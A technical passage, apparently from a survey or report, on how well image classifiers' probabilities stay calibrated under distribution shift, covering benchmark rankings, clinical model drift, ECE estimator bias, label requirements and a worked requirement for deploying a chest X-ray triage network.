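A team choosing a model may be able to accept a change in ECE under shift, as long as the model with the lowest ECE on clean data still has the lowest after the shift. The most optimistic evidence on this comes from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, whereas the 2019 benchmark had compared methods applied to a few fixed designs. The recent families with notably good calibration were mainly those without convolutions, the small filters that older networks slide across an image. Two of these families, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, also lost calibration more slowly as the shift grew. This gave Minderer and colleagues hope that progress on in-distribution calibration would carry over to shifted data.

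The satellite benchmark was much less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again on degraded images, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of encoder pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. At cloud strength 3, tau was 0.07. In about 64 of the 120 pairs, the encoder that was better calibrated on clean images was also better calibrated on degraded ones, only slightly more than the 60 expected by chance.

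Accuracy rankings were somewhat more stable under cloud, with a tau of 0.39. Clean accuracy also predicted ECE under cloud only weakly, with a tau of 0.27. The encoder with random filters had a clean ECE of 0.039, about the same as that of the trained encoders, but it had the highest ECE of all under the heaviest cloud.

Sixteen encoders are too few to measure tau precisely. For two unrelated rankings of 16 items, tau falls between about −0.36 and +0.36 95% of the time. A value of 0.07 is thus compatible with both no agreement and moderate agreement, and the 0.39 for accuracy is only just outside the range expected by chance. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide, and they rely on the decline of tau with increasing strength, which appeared for cloud, noise and blur. That pattern makes a fluke less likely, but the three results are not independent because they come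 from the same encoders and datasets.

Another reason for the low tau is that the encoders hardly differed in clean ECE, with averages for the three groups between 0.034 and 0.039. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, and on that many images chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 0.85 by about 0.01. Differences in ECE this small are hard to rank reliably even without a shift. The clean rankings also changed with the amount of training data. When the team cut it from 75% of what was available to 1%, the two ECE rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.28, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. The result therefore applies to a choice among models that all look well calibrated. It is little evidence of whether a model with a clean ECE of 0.20 would remain worse than one with 0.03.

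The rankings at cloud strengths 3 and 5 agreed with a tau of 0.72, so about 86% of pairs kept their order. Results under one type of degradation predicted results under another less well. Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated encoder under cloud from strength 2 upwards, but it ranked in the middle under motion blur. At motion blur strength 3, its ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a large vision transformer.

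Rankings of methods can also reverse. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways, variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single value, had by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It also had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the clean test set. It was difficult to use on larger problems and performed poorly on the advertising data. The ranking of methods was mostly consistent across the other datasets, but the ranking on handwritten digits did not predict it well.

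### What could explain the disagreement

The opposite results for ImageNet and satellite images conflict less than they seem to. In both cases accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) drifted upward. The newer ImageNet classifiers started out underconfident, which could offset some of this drift. The satellite models started out almost calibrated, so nearly all of the drift showed up as overconfidence. If Hekler and colleagues had reported only recalibrated models, their newer classifiers would have looked much more like the satellite models.

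The conflict over rankings is harder to resolve, though some of it could come from the choice of models. Minderer and colleagues covered a wide range of old and new designs, and large differences between families are more likely to survive a shift than small differences between 16 models that all start with low ECE. The strength of the shift matters too. In a separate experiment, Lehmann and colleagues trained models to label every pixel of an image, and added sensor noise. The tau between the clean and noisy ECE rankings was about 0.57 at the lowest noise strength and close to zero from strength 2 onwards. A clean ranking may well be useful only when the shift is mild.

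Architecture alone can't explain the good results on ImageNet, because they disappeared when Hekler and colleagues applied the same designs to medical images. The team fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks on four datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The ranking changed, and the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had the best accuracy and calibration on all four datasets, even though ResNet is the oldest of the designs. The team then applied 15 kinds of distortion to the skin images, and this time ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under distortion, so the choice of design made some difference.

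Hekler and colleagues conclude that robustness on ImageNet came mainly from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. In pretraining, a network learns general features before it is adapted to a specific task. The satellite results count against a simple version of this explanation. Eight of the encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the same domain as the test data, yet as a group they had a higher ECE than the photograph encoders at every strength of every degradation.

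Differences in how images are altered during pretraining may reconcile the two findings. Lehmann and colleagues point out that photograph encoders are often trained on blurred and recoloured images, while many satellite encoders are trained mostly with cropping, flipping and hiding parts of the image. Training on blurred images gives a network some exposure to the kind of damage that the test later applies. Lehmann and colleagues can't confirm this explanation, because their two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Hekler and colleagues have the same difficulty because they tested only one network of each design. Their older ViT and newer ConvNeXt had both been pretrained on versions of ImageNet with more than 20,000 classes, yet they fell on different sides of the divide, so the amount of pretraining data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

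Freezing the encoder is another difference, but calibration can worsen under shift even without it. In the medical experiments, Hekler and colleagues eventually unfroze and adjusted every layer, and ECE still rose under distortion. Whether adjusting every layer would have made the satellite models less overconfident remains untested.

Separating these causes would require training the same architecture several times, changing the pretraining images, the image alterations and the amount of later adjustment one at a time. The tests would need to include natural shifts, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) did for eight image tasks, and report the signed gap and accuracy before and after the shift. ECE alone would not distinguish a robust model from one whose underconfidence happened to cancel the drift.

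## Making calibration under shift a requirement before training

Snoek and Nado advise considering uncertainty under shift when training a model, although a team can also measure calibration afterwards and often repair it. The case for starting early depends on four claims, none of which holds for every system: decisions use the model's probabilities, deployment data will differ from the test data, nobody will quickly notice poor calibration, and some remedies are available only before training.

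### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a system can either act on a model's answer automatically or send the case to a person. A wrong automatic decision costs 10, a human review costs 1, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's answer is right with probability p, automating the case costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 1 when p is above 0.9, so the team automates every case where the model's confidence is above 0.9.

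If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, accepting a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 should cost 0.5 on average, half as much as reviewing it. If a shift leaves the model right on only 80% of these cases, the average cost rises to 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice as much as a review. On 1,000 such cases, the team loses 1,000 compared with reviewing them all, instead of saving the 500 it expected.

Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If the model is right on 97% of the cases where its confidence is 0.85, the team pays 1 to review each case when automating it would have cost 0.3 on average. Underconfidence can waste at most the cost of the review, whereas overconfidence can cost up to 9 more per case than a review would.

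Some calibration errors are harmless because they don't change any decision. For example, cases with a confidence of 0.99 are still worth automating if the model is right on 93% of them. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports that the calibration of models for delirium and sepsis shifted without affecting their clinical utility.

Calibration is also unnecessary when a decision needs only a ranking. If radiologists read every X-ray the same day and use a model only to choose the order, wrong probabilities do no harm as long as the order is right. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) adds that an uncalibrated model can run at a fixed threshold if the team has measured the model's error rates at that threshold on external data. The team can't use such a model with a threshold that assumes a prediction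 of 0.3 means a 30% risk.

A team that takes this route still needs local data. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the score is not an absolute probability and that each health system chooses its own alert threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at four health systems after each had fine-tuned it on its own patients. It ranked patients well at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Emory's threshold would have caught less than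 60% of cases at Michigan.

### How much the data in use will differ

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that developers should expect medical models to face a shift, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted. In a new setting, the 95% range for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would predict too many deaths or too few.

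The direction of the error also varied for EuroSCORE, a statistical model that estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite data from Great Britain and Ireland, where it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the actual rate was 2.8%. At a Latin American hospital, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found that the newer version underestimated the risk, predicting a death rate of 3.1% when 7.9% of patients died. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't prepare for it by lowering all its probabilities in advance.

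Distribution shift can occur even within the hospital where a model was developed. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and Li, 2021) compares how a model for hospital-acquired infections performed on past records and in live use. The model did slightly worse in live use, mainly because the hospital accessed and extracted the data differently, rather than because patients or care had changed.

Calibration sometimes degrades only slightly under shift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven overpredicted risk, though they ranked patients as well as before. The overprediction grew for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random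 forest. The test used historical records rather than a deployment, but it suggests that the choice of model affects how quickly calibration decays.

### A deployment in which calibration drifted

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. Each cell below gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that:

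| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: risk from CT and MR images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The calibration slope compares differences in predicted log odds with differences in actual log odds. It is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 when the probabilities are too extreme. At validation, if System A gave one group of patients ten times the odds of another, the actual odds differed by about a factor of ten. Later, when the slope was 0.71, they differed by only a factor of 10^0.71, or about five.

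In the first six months, the AUC of Systems A and B fell by just 0.01, so a team that tracked only ranking would probably have missed the calibration problem. However, System D's AUC had already fallen by 0.03 when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1, so calibration doesn't always degrade first.

In System A, missing inputs had a much stronger statistical link to the falling slope than changes in patient demographics did. Kopanitsa treats this as an association, not proof of cause. The evidence comes from one author at one organisation, who anonymised the systems and could not release the data. The study also excluded any system that its operators had retrained or whose thresholds they had changed, so it can't show how often hospitals notice drift and fix it. Still, System A's calibration kept getting worse even though outcomes arrived within three days, so fast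 labels are not enough unless somebody compares them with the predictions.

### When a later repair is enough

A team that gets labels quickly and uses them to update its model has less reason to plan for shift before training. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several retraining schedules for a model that predicts whether a child will be admitted to hospital, an outcome staff learn soon afterwards. Weekly retraining gave an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.052 without retraining. If a decision can tolerate an ECE of 0.05, even retraining may be unnecessary.

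When labels arrive slowly, even a simple recalibration may come too late. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. AUC was no worse than before, but ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081. Adding one constant to the log odds cut ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. They calculated the constant from the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which a lender learns only after setting the terms, so they present the correction as a diagnosis and not as a method a lender could have used at the time.

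Some labels are never observed, such as whether an applicant rejected by a lender would have repaid. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to treat a patient successfully, nobody sees what would have happened without the treatment. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and recalibrating it on these outcomes would lower the predicted risk for the patients who need treatment.

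### Which choices have to come early

Some remedies for miscalibration under shift are still possible after training, but they take much more work by then. For example, a team that trains a model on data from all its hospitals has no unseen hospital left to test it on, so it would have to find another hospital or train again. Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models on data from several sites and leaving out each site in turn.

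Changing the pretrained network later means repeating the fine-tuning, recalibration and tests. An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the computation for every prediction, which matters if the hospital has already bought hardware for only one network. A team can label old X-rays years later only if somebody kept them together with the model's outputs. These are reasons to decide early, but a team with an existing model doesn't necessarily have to start again.

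### Writing the requirement down

A useful requirement specifies the decision, the scores at which errors matter, and the largest signed calibration gap the team will accept at those scores. It also specifies the expected shifts, the groups for which the limit must hold, when labels will arrive, and the fallback. For example, suppose a network that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and not urgent was developed at one hospital and will move to a second. X-rays that it confidently classifies as not urgent join a routine queue, and a radiologist reads the others within the hour. The numbers in this example are illustrative and, as before, use a penalty of 10 for an urgent X-ray in the routine queue and 1 for a prompt reading.

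| Item | Entry for the second hospital |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Routine queue, or a radiologist's reading within the hour |
| Score range where errors matter | Probability of "not urgent" above 0.95, where the system acts alone |
| Largest tolerable signed gap | +0.05 at any score in that range; at least 40% of X-rays must still join the routine queue automatically |
| Shifts expected | New site; more portable machines; live images instead of archived ones; winter infections; older patients; 30% urgent cases instead of 20% |
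| Groups for which it must hold | Each type of machine; children, adults and patients over 75; emergency and ward patients |
| When labels arrive | Same day for prompt readings, within five days for the routine queue; a second radiologist checks a random sample |
| Fallback | A radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour |

Based on costs alone, the threshold would be 0.9, but any overconfidence would then make borderline cases more expensive to automate than to read promptly. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves room for a gap of 0.05. It also sends a calibrated model's cases between 0.9 and 0.95 to a radiologist, which wastes at most 0.5 per case. The 40% minimum rules out a model that gives every X-ray the base rate of 0.8. Such a model would never reach the threshold, so it would meet the limit on the gap.

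The team can check part of this before training. If the change in urgent cases is a pure label shift, the odds rule turns a correct 0.95 at the first hospital into 0.917 at the second, which uses up 0.033 of the permitted 0.05. If 40% of the X-rays were urgent, the correct probability would be 0.877, and label shift alone would make the model fail. Frequencies can differ by much more than this. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of children with Kawasaki disease, the predicted heart complication occurred in 2.4% of patients at one hospital and 9.7% at another, and the model needed recalibrating. The X-ray team should find out how many urgent cases the second hospital sees before choosing a design.

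The list of groups includes machines because a network can learn to rely on signs of which machine was used instead of on the patient's anatomy. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient characteristics, scanner and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance. A network like that could meet the limit on average and still be badly overconfident on images from portable machines.

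Labels need a definition as well as a date. In another of their examples, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52. When experts disagree this often, a change in who writes the reports could by itself move the measured gap by more than 0.05. The second reading of a random sample lets the team estimate how much of the gap comes from the labels.

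The fallback has to be feasible on the day the team needs it. If the hospital has cut its radiology shifts because the network handles half of the X-rays, the remaining radiologists can no longer read them all within the hour. The requirement should state which staff would do this work and who has the authority to switch off the automatic routing.

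## Measuring calibration under shift before release

To check a requirement like the one for the X-ray network, a team needs data that differ from the source data in the ways the team expects. The usual test set is a random sample of the source data, so it has the same hospitals, machines and months as the training set. The team therefore needs extra test sets with known shifts, and enough labels to tell a gap of 0.05 from chance.

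### Building shifted test sets

The most realistic method is to keep all of one hospital's images out of training, model selection and recalibration, then test on them at the end. Repeating this for each hospital gives a separate calibration estimate for each one. Teams can also hold out machines, time periods or patient groups. Holding out a machine shows the effect of a change in how images form, and holding out the final year shows the effect of gradual changes in patients and care.

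*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tested models on mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays from a second collection. The X-ray collections differed in scanners, patients and disease frequency. Real sites also often differ in several ways at once, so a large calibration gap at a held-out site doesn't show which difference caused it or which fix would work.

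Artificial corruptions change one thing at a time, and the images keep their existing labels, so the team doesn't need to label them again. The team can plot the signed gap against the strength of the blur to find where the gap passes the limit, then check whether any of its machines produce images that blurred. Ovadia and colleagues reported the quartiles and extremes across all 16 types of distortion at each strength. This is better than reporting only an average, which can hide one type that does great damage.

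Resampling a test set changes its label frequencies. Suppose the first hospital's test set has 200 urgent X-rays and 800 others. Keeping all the urgent ones and a random 371 of the others raises the urgent share from 20% to 35% without changing what each class looks like. If the model was calibrated on the original set, the odds rule implies that X-rays it scores 0.95 for "not urgent" will now be non-urgent only about 90% of the time, a gap of about 0.05, which is the most permitted. Testing on the resampled set shows whether the model's existing errors widen this gap and whether a correction for the new frequencies works.

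Results on synthetic corruptions may not hold for natural shifts. A corruption damages every image in the same way, but in a natural shift, image quality and disease can change together, because hospitals use portable machines mostly for patients too ill to move. Corruptions also leave label frequencies and labelling rules unchanged. Density-aware calibration, a recalibration method, adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far its internal features lie from those of known images. It had contributed to the best published results on artificially corrupted photographs, but its effect varied across the eight natural tasks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* It helped substantially on mammograms, made some combinations worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the others.

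### Why ECE misleads on small test sets

ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.8 to a group of 100 cases. On average 80 of its answers are right, but the observed accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. If every group has 100 cases and an accuracy near 0.8, the model's measured ECE will average about 0.03, even though its true calibration error is zero. Halving this bias takes four times as many cases in each group.

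ECE's upward bias can look like the effect of a shift. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.005 with 1,000 cases per group and an accuracy of 0.95, but 0.05 on a small held-out site with 50 cases per group and an accuracy of 0.70. A team that compared the two would conclude that calibration had become ten times worse, even though it was perfect on both. To check for this, the team can repeatedly draw random labels from the model's own probabilities and compute ECE each time, which shows the values a calibrated model would produce on a test set of that size.

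Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, with confidences modelled on those of a 110-layer network. With 200 cases and 15 groups of equal width, ECE was systematically large for a perfectly calibrated model. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a group has a true gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, chance rarely changes the gap's sign, so the sampling errors mostly cancel. Groups with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than groups of equal width.

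Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose half of the cases in a group have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. Both averages are 0.85, so the group adds nothing to ECE, although every confidence is wrong by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma (*Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2019) prove that, sampling noise aside, grouping never makes the error look larger than it is. For a recalibrated network on ImageNet, they estimated an error of about 0.02 with 15 groups and at least twice that with finer groups. Using more groups hides less error but adds noise, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the number of groups and cases.

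ECE is usually computed only from the model's top answer. Suppose a model gives each skin image in a set a probability of 0.60 for a harmless mole, 0.05 for melanoma and 0.35 for other conditions, and the actual frequencies are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. ECE is zero, although melanoma is four times as common as the model predicts. Wang describes a classwise version that averages the error over all classes, but with hundreds of classes, one dangerous class barely affects the average, so it is better to measure that class separately.

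### Better estimators and their assumptions

The debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues analyse squares each group's gap and subtracts the expected noise, a(1 − a) / (n − 1), where a is the group's accuracy and n its number of cases. In the example above this is 0.16 / 99, or 0.0016, which is also the average squared gap that chance produces (0.04²). The number of labels the debiased estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the number the uncorrected estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of groups. The correction doesn't recover errors that cancel within a group, and Lane notes that the result can be slightly negative.

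Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of groups from the data, adding equal-sized groups as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence. For ten networks, they used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods. Their estimator led to the same choice as a more careful estimate of the true error for seven networks, and ordinary ECE did so for three. However, their method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and they treat shifts between data splits as negligible. The assumption about accuracy fails if a model is most confident about a kind of image that it usually gets wrong, which can happen on shifted data.

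Smoothed estimators replace the groups with a weighted average over nearby confidences. They rely on accuracy changing gradually with confidence, and the smoothing width replaces the number of groups as the setting to choose. Lane describes a version that sets the width automatically.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure calibration error on different cases from those they use to estimate the correct probabilities. For two classes, they fit a recalibration map on four fifths of the test set and apply it to the rest, repeating this until every case has been held out once. They use the map only to judge whether each probability is too low or too high. If it is too low, the case contributes the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability, and if it is too high, the probability minus the outcome. These contributions average to the true gap where the map gives the right direction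 and lower the estimate where it gives the wrong one, so the expected estimate is never above the true error.

One study compared 17 estimators of calibration error for two-class models, using labels simulated from known probabilities. Most estimators that reused the same cases overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for the held-out versions. But for the average absolute gap, ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) with equal-sized groups was about as accurate as the study's default method, and estimators that reused cases were better at ranking models. All the classifiers used tabular data and many were already well calibrated, so the results may not apply to badly shifted images.

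An estimate of calibration error that tends to be too low can reveal miscalibration but can't certify that a model is calibrated. Certification requires an upper bound on the error, and *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2025) shows that no such bound is possible without assumptions about how the true rate varies with the model's output. One option is to assume that the true rate rises with the output. Another is to add a little random noise to the outputs, which makes the relation smooth and barely reduced ranking ability in the paper's tests. Even then, certifying the error to within 0.01 or 0.02 takes about ten million labelled cases. No hospital has that many, so it makes sense to test calibration at the few scores where errors change decisions.

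### What a test report should contain

A proper scoring rule belongs in the report because ECE alone would give the base-rate model a perfect score. The three parts of the Brier score (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) also show what kind of repair would help. Suppose a two-class model gives half of its cases a high probability of disease and the other half a low one. Half of all cases have the disease on each test set, so uncertainty is 0.25 throughout:

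| Test set | Model's outputs | Actual rates | Reliability (calibration error) | Resolution (ability to separate cases) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Site A | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |
| Site B | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Reliability is the average squared difference between outputs and actual rates, and resolution is the average squared difference between the actual rates and the overall rate of 0.5. The two sites have the same Brier score for different reasons. At Site A, perfect recalibration would lower the score by 0.0225, to 0.1875. At Site B, recalibration would not lower the score, because the model is calibrated and has lost only resolution. Most of the loss at Site A also comes from resolution, so recalibration alone would recover less than half of it.

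Brier scores aren't directly comparable between test sets with different label frequencies. A model that always predicts the base rate scores 0.25 on a test set where half the cases are positive and 0.09 on one where 10% are. The report should give this baseline beside each score.

The report should also include the signed gap, because overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence and because a shift can lower the ECE of an underconfident model. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each group of predictions, shows errors that cancel out in the overall signed gap. With accuracy on the vertical axis, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, though Wang's survey describes it the other way round. Each point needs an interval. With 100 cases and an accuracy of 0.8, the 95% interval is about ±0.08, so a point 0.05 off the diagonal is weak evidence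 of miscalibration.

Results for each shift and patient group show where the model fails. The team should report the worst result beside the average because the hospital with the largest gap has to work with that gap. Chance also exaggerates the worst result most. Among 12 groups of 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.8 would have a largest signed gap of about +0.065 on average by chance alone. The team should therefore retest the worst group on new cases before drawing conclusions from its result.

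The last item to measure is calibration error near the decision threshold. If 5% of cases lie there and the model is overconfident by 0.20 on them, they add only 0.01 to expected calibration error (ECE), but they may be the cases the system handles wrongly.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose the model's confidence near a threshold is p₀, and the team wants to notice if accuracy there is really p₁. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of labels is roughly:

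n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, n is about 530. A common shortcut, choosing n only to get a 95% interval of ±0.05, takes about 246 labels but would miss a true gap of 0.05 about half the time. For the X-ray network's threshold, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, n is about 185, because measured accuracies near 1 vary less by chance.

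All of these cases have to lie near the threshold. If 5% of X-rays do, the team needs about 3,700 X-rays to find 185. It can run the network on all 3,700 and ask radiologists to label only those near the threshold. Each machine type and patient group needs its own 185, although one X-ray can count towards its machine, its age group and its ward at the same time. Several images of one patient count for less than the same number from different patients, because the network's errors on one patient's images tend to be alike.

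The model should pass only if the whole interval for the gap lies below the limit, because a test can fail to detect a gap that is too large. Models whose true gap is well below the limit need fewer labels to pass. With a limit of 0.05, a model with a true gap of 0.03 needs roughly six times as many labels as a model with no gap, because its margin is 0.02 rather than 0.05.

### When annotators disagree

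The size of the gap also depends on how the team turns several opinions into one label. Suppose 80% of radiologists would call a certain kind of image "not urgent", and the model gives that answer a confidence of 0.80. If one randomly chosen radiologist labels each image, the model is calibrated. If five radiologists vote, the majority says "not urgent" 94% of the time, and the same model looks underconfident by 0.14. A hospital that uses single readings and one that uses panels of five would therefore report different gaps even if their patients, images and model were the same. Test sets need the same labelling procedure if a team wants to compare them.

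*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured calibration against the full spread of annotators' answers. The image data had about 51 annotations per photograph, and the language data had 100 judgments per pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the spread of answers, then used the Brier score to score both against the spread on new cases. The single-label temperature did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.003 on images and 0.079 on language.

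The language result probably overstates the effect of disagreement. The first temperature should have given a low ECE against majority labels if its fitting data resembled the test data. On one of the two sets of sentence pairs, however, its ECE was between 0.15 and 0.24, and the temperature fitted to the spread cut this to about 0.05. Much of that gap may therefore come from an ordinary difference between the fitting and test data. Dogah also treats part of the evidence from this set as inconclusive, because the models were only 50–53% accurate on it.

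The spread of readers' labels is the right target when the model predicts how a reader would grade an image. If readers split 60/40, the model's probabilities should match that split. But if the model predicts cancer and a biopsy can settle the question, the split reflects how hard the image is to read, and the true probability of cancer may be quite different. Teams should keep the individual labels in both cases, since they can't be recovered from a majority vote.

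### What passing the tests justifies

No set of tests can cover the shift that will occur after release, but a failed test is still useful. A model whose calibration error exceeds the limit under mild blur or at one of the development hospitals isn't ready for release under those conditions. A pass justifies less confidence about release than a failure does, and how much less depends on the test.

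Passing the calibration test in every patient group protects a model against changes in the mix of those groups. At any output, the signed gap for a mixed population is the weighted average of the groups' gaps, so it can't exceed the largest group gap in size. Testing by age group would have caught the earlier pneumonia model's gaps of +0.20 for adults and −0.20 for children, which cancelled in the test set. The protection covers only groups that the team recorded, and only while the true rates within each group stay the same.

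Passing at held-out hospitals is evidence that a model will pass at new ones, but the sample size for that claim is the number of hospitals. If a model passes at all ten, and these are a random sample of the places where it might be deployed, it could still fail at up to 26% of such places, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals with no failures, and adding images from the same ten would not lower it.

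Corruption tests justify confidence only for the types and strengths tested, since the best-calibrated model under one type of degradation can be mediocre under another. None of these tests protects against a later change in what the labels mean, which is one reason to repeat them after release. If the X-ray network passes, that would justify automatic routing at the second hospital for the machines and patient groups in the test, as long as urgent cases stay within the tested range. X-rays from a new type of machine should go to a radiologist until the team has tested the network on that type.

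## Choosing, training and recalibrating a single model

Before release, the team moving its X-ray network to a second hospital may have no labelled images from there. With source data alone, it can still choose which pretrained network to start from, which loss to train with and how to recalibrate. The widest comparison of these choices on natural shifts is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks, each with a source dataset and at least one shifted test set:

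| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Disease or no finding in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, disease frequency |
| Grade of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 5 | Camera, patients, disease frequency |
| Tumour in tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Animal species in wildlife camera images | 182 | Location, species frequency |
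| Living things in photographs | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
| Living things and objects in photographs | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and clip art; class frequency |

For each task, they trained six network designs from random starting weights. They also fine-tuned four foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images), plus a fifth for the medical tasks. They repeated this with five training methods and compared ten ways of recalibrating the results, using ECE and the Brier score on clean and shifted test data.

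Roschewitz and colleagues used the same strength for each training method across all tasks, chosen for good average calibration on source data. A team with no data from the place of use is in a similar position, because it can't tune anything on the shift it will meet.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method used. The Brier score showed the clearest improvement, partly because the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, but ECE fell too. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on clean data as well.

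Size doesn't seem to explain why foundation models were better calibrated, although they are often larger than the networks they replace. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse as size increased among networks trained from scratch. They also compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with an equally large one of the same design that started from the weights of DINOv2, a foundation model. The pretrained version was better calibrated. The comparison covers one design and doesn't show what it is about pretraining that helps. Foundation models such as CLIP were trained on huge numbers of images from the web, so sketches and clip art may have been closer to their training data. That would less easily explain an advantage on a new mammography scanner.

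The satellite benchmark doesn't support going further and picking a network pretrained on the same kind of image as the task. Satellite encoders became more overconfident than photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues also found that the satellite encoders had almost no advantage in clean accuracy, averaging 0.847 against 0.839. The choice of input channels doesn't explain the gap in calibration, because on the two datasets where every encoder received identical colour images, ECE at cloud strength 3 was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others.

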